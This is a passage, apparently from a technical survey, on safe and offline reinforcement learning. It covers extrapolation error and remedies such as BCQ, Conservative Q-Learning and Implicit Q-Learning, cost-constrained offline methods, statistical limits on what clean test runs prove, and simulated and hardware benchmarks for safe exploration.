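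In another simulation, the squared error of ordinary importance sampling was 1.4 times that of the embedding method with 10 actions and 12.4 times with 5,000. The embedding method was still mostly better when the baseline left up to 900 of 1,000 actions untried. On real data from an online fashion shop with 240 items, it beat ordinary importance sampling in about 80 per cent of runs, but only when an automatic procedure selected which parts of the embedding to use. The policy that collected those data chose items uniformly at random, so it could show any of them. The real data therefore support the method for rare actions and large catalogues, but the evidence on untried actions comes only from simulations.

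*Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes action embeddings from a model trained to predict reward, because good embeddings are hard to define by hand.

### Why neural networks overvalue untried actions

Importance sampling has no estimate for an untried action. A neural network always has one, and this causes a different problem. In Q-learning, the network learns to match the target

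r + γ·max Q(s′,a′),

where the maximum covers all actions a′ in the next state s′. Many of these actions may be missing from the records. Suppose one recorded action is worth 6, and ten untried ones are each worth 5, with independent estimation errors that have a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 8.1 on average. The agent will usually prefer an untried action, and the inflated value enters the target for the previous state, so the error spreads backwards through the task.

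An agent that could act would try the overvalued action, observe a poor result and lower its estimate. With fixed records it can't make this correction. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the problem extrapolation error and show its effects on a simulated one-legged robot. They trained an agent on three sets of records, with no trials of its own:

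- One million steps with a lot of random variation in the actions, collected by another agent during its training.
- The records of an agent that was learning at the same time, so that both trained on identical data with the same algorithm.
- One million steps from an expert.

In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data. The second case isolates the cause best, because the two agents differed mainly in which of them chose the actions. Only the collecting agent encountered the consequences of its own mistakes. In the third case, the offline agent soon learned to prefer actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates grew without limit. Good demonstrations did not prevent this, since they contained no examples of what happens after a bad action.

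*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar problem in Atari games. When all the data came from one policy, existing algorithms did worse than that policy.

### Three remedies

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), restricts the agent to actions similar to those in the records. A generative network learns which actions are likely in the records for a given state and proposes several of them. A second network can adjust each proposal by at most Φ, and the agent takes the adjusted action with the highest estimated value. BCQ imitates the records when there is one proposal and Φ = 0, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of proposals and Φ increase.

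BCQ trains two value networks to estimate future value and gives more weight to the lower estimate, which reduces the value assigned to states where the two estimates differ. In every test task, BCQ matched or beat the policy that collected the data. When the data came from an expert that acted at random 30 per cent of the time, BCQ did much better than that expert. However, the recorded actions may include harmful ones. The generative network may produce such an action as a candidate, and the agent then avoids it only if the value networks rate it below the alternatives.

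*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) allows all actions but lowers the estimates for unfamiliar ones. Conservative safety critics reverse this technique by giving the added term the opposite sign. When the estimates are stored in a table, one update subtracts α·(p/q − 1) from the ordinary target, where p is again the policy's probability of taking the action and q is the action's share of the records. In the four-action example, suppose the policy takes B and D half the time each, and α = 0.4. The estimate for B falls from 7 to 6.6 and the estimate for D falls from 9 to 5.4, so the agent now prefers B. The estimates for A and C rise by 0.4 because the policy does not take them.

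Kumar and colleagues prove that, if the penalty weight α is large enough, Conservative Q-Learning's estimate of the policy's average value in each recorded state is a lower bound on the true value. The method does not guarantee a lower bound for each action. The proof assumes that every action was recorded at least once in each of those states, so it doesn't cover untried actions. A neural network will usually lower the estimates for untried actions too, but how far depends on how it generalises. Kumar and colleagues report final returns that were often two to five times those of earlier methods.

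The third remedy is to avoid asking the network about untried actions at all. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) replaces the maximum in the target with a state value V(s′) learned only from recorded actions. Training V minimises

|τ − 1(u < 0)|·u², with u = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The term 1(u < 0) is 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ above 0.5, errors count more when V is too low than when it is too high, so V moves towards the value of the better recorded actions. Suppose a state has two equally common recorded actions, worth 4 and 8. With τ = 0.5, V is their average, 6. It rises to 6.8 with τ = 0.7 and to 7.6 with τ = 0.9, and approaches 8 as τ approaches 1.

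The policy then imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q − V)). With β = 1, the action worth 8 has about 55 times the weight of the one worth 4, so the policy takes it 98 per cent of the time. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high value of τ lowered total performance by 16 per cent.

A policy can still take untried actions after training, even if training avoided them. Suppose half the recorded drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right. If the policy network describes its action by a single normal distribution, the best fit is centred between the two, and the car drives straight at the obstacle.

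### Adding a cost limit

BCQ, Conservative Q-Learning and Implicit Q-Learning aim to earn reward and don't enforce a cost budget. *More for Less* (2023) notes that offline methods for large problems often ignore whether the new policy reliably improves on the baseline. Offline safe reinforcement learning adds a cost budget. In the form that *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes, the agent must also satisfy D(π,π_b) ≤ ε, where D measures how far the new policy departs from the baseline. Without this limit, the agent could appear to meet the budget by choosing untried actions whose cost the network underestimates. If D is the KL divergence and the actions form a finite list, any positive probability for an action that the baseline never takes makes D infinite, so the constraint prevents the agent from discovering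 new actions, as SPIBB does.

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes offline learning with cost limits as less studied than offline learning without them. Its algorithm, O3SRL, alternates between running an existing offline method and adjusting the trade-off between reward and cost, so designers can reuse methods built only for reward. The sequence model in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has separate value networks for reward and cost. The user sets the cost threshold when the policy runs, and after each step the program subtracts the cost incurred from what remains of that threshold.

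For safe policy improvement, *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses further kinds of shared structure, and *Deep SPI* (2025) uses learned models of the environment.

*LexiSafe* (2026) first trains a low-cost policy that stays close to the baseline, then fine-tunes the same network for reward with Implicit Q-Learning. Fine-tuning can undo what the network learned about safety, so this phase still penalises cost. Both phases use only recorded data.

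Fine-tuning by acting in the real environment brings back the risk of untried actions. If the offline value network overrates such an action, the agent may take it in its first episode and learn that it is harmful only by causing the harm. The agent therefore still needs a separate safety check, such as SOOPER's. On the real race car, SOOPER used a policy learned from recorded driving as its fallback.

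## Testing whether exploration was safe and whether generalisation helped

Proofs of safety depend on assumptions that may be false for a particular machine, and many neural-network methods have no proof for the version people run. Judging a system or a paper therefore also requires test results for the specific kind of safety it claims. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes methods that are safe during training from methods that break constraints while learning but produce a policy that respects them. Safety during training can mean that no step breaks a limit, or only that the expected cost of every episode stays within a set limit.

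| Claim | What to measure | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| No violation at any step | Every step of every learning run, from the first | A low average cost |
| Expected cost within budget in every episode | The average cost of each episode over many learning runs | An average over all of training |
| Safe after training | New episodes with the finished policy | Costs from earlier versions of the policy |

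Suppose an agent trains for 1,000 episodes with a cost budget of 25 per episode. Its expected cost is 65 in each of the first 200 episodes and 15 in each of the remaining 800. The final policy is well within budget and the average cost over training is exactly 25, yet the agent was over budget for 200 episodes. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. This measure includes early mistakes, although they acknowledge that a much longer run can average those mistakes away. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, also report a cumulative violation, which counts only costs above the budget. In the example, the agent exceeds the budget by 40 in a fifth of the episodes, so the average excess is 0.2 × 40/25 = 0.32, or 32 per cent of the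 budget.

Tomilin and colleagues compared these measures for four constrained methods on a simulated humanoid with a speed limit. All four were within budget at the end of training. Three had exceeded the budget during training, one of them by an average of more than the budget itself, and the fourth had barely learned the task.

Papers also measure violations over different parts of training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports how often and by how much its agents exceeded the limit during training. *CSPO* (2026) counts violations only after the first 30 per cent of training, which leaves out the period when the agent has the least experience.

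An average can also hide rare episodes with very high costs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes for finished policies from five standard constrained algorithms. On three navigation tasks, this average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average across all episodes, but on one task with a budget of 25, CPO had a mean cost of 19 overall and 139 in the worst tenth. In simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods kept even the worst tenth within budget. Each navigation result comes from at most four training runs, with 100 test episodes per run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the excess is far too large to be explained by chance.

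### What a clean record proves

If a system fails with probability p in each independent run, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the limit is

p ≈ 3/n.

Three hundred clean runs therefore support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 per cent, and a claim of 0.1 per cent needs about 3,000. One failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent. For very small n, the exact formula for the 95 per cent upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives 63 per cent for three clean runs and 45 per cent for five. The race-car tests of SBSRL and SOOPER had three and five runs. Even if every run stayed within budget throughout, these tests can't rule out a failure rate of around one half.

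Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero does not show that a treatment is harmless, and asks how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for harm. A robot's log that records only emergency stops, for example, would miss a joint that is slowly wearing out. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 clean runs were on a wet floor, the limit for wet floors is about 10 per cent.

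The number n must count independent runs. A robot that takes 300,000 steps in one run adds only one to n, because each step starts where the last one ended and all of them depend on the same machine, model and settings. If the assumed lengthscale is wrong for half of all machines, there is about an even chance that a test on one machine will use one for which the lengthscale is right. In that case, more steps on the same machine will not reveal the problem.

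Separate runs can also share a cause of failure. SBSRL completed 25 runs on each simulated task without a safety violation. If those runs were independent, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the chance of an unsafe run would be 11 per cent. But Vignola and colleagues started them from only five models. If the starting model largely determines whether a run is safe, there were in effect only five tests, and the limit is 45 per cent.

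Counting cost-free episodes is not enough to support a claim about expected cost. Suppose an episode has a 10 per cent chance of costing 300 and otherwise costs nothing. Its expected cost is 30, above a budget of 25, but there is a 73 per cent chance that three episodes will all cost nothing. It takes 29 episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one costly episode.

### Checking the bounds on hidden actions

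More runs on a real machine mean more risk, but an engineer can check the confidence bounds without any new trials:

1. Hide some of the tried actions.
2. Fit the model to the remaining data, with the same kernel, noise level and β.
3. Compute the bounds for the hidden actions, and widen them to allow for the noise in a single reading.
4. Count how often the hidden readings lie inside.

This check tests calibration, which Rothfuss and colleagues also tested on earlier tasks to choose a kernel. It can cover only a sample of the actions, whereas a safety proof requires the bounds to hold for all of them at once.

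In the Gaussian-process example, the agent had readings of 1.5 at x = 0 and 1.4 at x = 0.5. Suppose it then tried x = 1 and read 0.2. When the engineer hides this reading, the model predicts 1.03 at x = 1, with a standard deviation of 0.34. With β = 2 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, a new reading there should lie between 0.32 and 1.74. The hidden reading is below this range, which is a sign that the model may be overconfident. Because 0.2 is still above the safety threshold of 0, the engineer gets this warning before any reading has fallen below the threshold.

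If the model is right, about one of 50 hidden readings should fall below its lower limit, so one such miss could be chance. Six would fall below their limits only about 0.1 per cent of the time, if the errors were independent.

Hiding actions at random makes the check easier, because a hidden action usually has close neighbours in the remaining data from which its value can be predicted. An exploring agent has to predict values at the edge of its data, so it is better to hide whole blocks of neighbouring actions, or to predict each trial only from earlier ones. The engineer should also report how wide the bounds are, as Rothfuss and colleagues do.

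Even a demanding version of the check is seriously limited because all the hidden actions come from the region the agent has already visited. In the example of two drugs that are harmful only in combination, the model would correctly predict any single-drug trials an engineer hid. Passing the check is therefore only weak evidence about actions outside that region, although failing it is good evidence that the bounds are too narrow.

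### Measuring what generalisation saved

Researchers can find out what shared structure contributed by running the same method without it. In a Gaussian process, they would set the kernel to zero between different actions, so that each trial gives information only about the action tried. The seed set, safety requirement and permitted failure probability must stay the same.

The following invented results for the two-dial machine show why. The machine has 2,500 settings, 200 of which are harmful. The seed is the usual setting, which has a reward of 10.

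| Method | Unsafe trials | Safe settings found | Total trials | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a kernel | 0 | 1,400 | 60 | 14 |
| With a kernel, counting four tuning runs | 7 | 1,400 | 300 | 14 |
| No shared structure, same safety requirement | 0 | 1 | 60 | 10 |
| No shared structure, no safety requirement | 200 | 2,300 | 2,500 | 15 |

Under the same safety requirement, an agent without shared structure can't leave its seed setting, so the kernel added 1,399 safe settings and 4 units of reward. The difference of 200 unsafe trials from the last row doesn't measure the kernel's effect, because that agent was not trying to be safe. The second row includes the trials in which the engineer tested other lengthscales on the machine. All the harm happened in those trials, so a paper that reported only the final run would omit it.

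When every action must meet a threshold, weakening the shared structure, for example by shortening the lengthscale, is more informative than removing it completely. Under a baseline requirement, an agent without shared structure can still use its surplus to try new actions, so removing the structure completely is a more useful comparison in that setting.

Simão and Spaan's taxi experiment with recorded data comes close to this design because it compared SPIBB with and without pooled records under the same kind of restriction on policy changes. Tests of safe exploration often remove a component other than generalisation. For example, the version of SBSRL that checks only the average model still generalises between actions, so comparing it with the full method shows the value of the uncertainty estimate.

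Researchers need to report reward and the number of safe actions found along with violations, because an agent can avoid violations by doing very little. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports that adding signals from a vision-language model lowered the rate of catastrophes from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent on its hardest simulated driving task. But 28.6 per cent of the new method's episodes had zero cost and very low reward, compared with 5.2 per cent for the standard method. The paper acknowledges that passive behaviour may explain part of the improvement.

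Tuning can also change which method looks best. On a task in which a robot pushes a block, Tomilin and colleagues changed a single setting that limits the size of policy updates. This raised the rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, ahead of the previous leader. Scores are also less certain when they come from only a few runs. Averaged over eight tasks, the margin of error was about 90 per cent of the mean score with two runs, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks, three runs gave a narrower margin than 20 because the first few happened to have similar scores.

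### Simulated test suites

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was an early suite for measuring progress towards agents that respect safety constraints during training. Its 18 constrained environments combine three simulated robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. By default, each step is given a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe, such as entering a marked area or touching a fragile object, and 0 otherwise, so a light touch counts as much as a violent collision. In Ray and colleagues' tests, adding a Lagrangian penalty to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, reduced its final cost above the allowed limit by 97 per cent, but also its reward by 76 per cent.

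*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a successor that also has running tasks with speed limits, where each step above the limit adds a cost of 1. Tetteh and Fleming used episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25, so a robot could break the speed limit 25 times in every episode and still count as safe. In the navigation tasks, a step that breaks several rules at once can add a cost of more than 1.

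According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), Safety-Gymnasium, like its predecessor, is meant to test whether agents can learn without giving up safety during training. Papers that use it do not always report safety during training. *SB-TRPO* (2025) gives a probability of safety as well as an average cost, but it averages rewards and costs over the latest 50 training episodes. In a run of 20 million steps with 1,000 steps per episode, the final average covers 0.25 per cent of training. Scores from different papers may also not be comparable, since *SafeDreamer* (2023), for example, changed the cameras and the state description.

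The Real-World RL suite, from *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), treats safety as a set of predefined constraints, as did the 2019 paper on the same challenges. A violation is a step that breaks one of them. The 2019 paper also warns that violations are rare in the logs of real systems, and that operators often take constraints for granted and don't write them down. A simulated suite avoids this difficulty because its designers specify every constraint.

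To test a guarantee, researchers must state the seed set and the regularity assumption, then see what happens when an assumption fails. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides a suitable test suite, which can apply repeatable disturbances to a robot's controls, measurements and inertia.

CRAX makes large numbers of runs practical. On one graphics processor, 500 million steps of ordinary PPO on its robot-arm task take 13 minutes, so 300 runs would take less than three days and 3,000 about four weeks. Some of its costs also grow with severity, such as how far a foot enters a forbidden area. But on two of its eight tasks at the easiest level, even an agent that ignored costs finished within budget, so meeting the budget on those tasks doesn't show that a safety method works. Tomilin and colleagues tested only limits on expected cost and did not include model-based methods.

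### Tests on hardware

More papers now include tests on real robots, but many of them test only a finished policy. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) transferred policies from simulation to a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training. This shows that the policies work outside the simulator, but not that exploration would be safe there, because all of it took place in simulation.

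In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) counted how often a real humanoid robot broke limits on joint position, speed, torque and collisions. A policy trained with a safe learning method broke these limits 10.04 times per second. A filter that corrected the policy's actions reduced this to 0.80 times per second. On a robot arm, the filter eliminated violations.

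Learning on the real machine tests safe exploration more directly. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a method that can fine-tune a policy on a real air-hockey robot, and reports that the method's safety layer slows learning, especially at the start. The race-car tests of SOOPER and SBSRL also involved learning on the machine, but repeating them often enough to show that the failure rate is low would take a lot of work. At 75 episodes per run, 300 learning runs of SBSRL's car would take 22,500 episodes, each with a manual reset.
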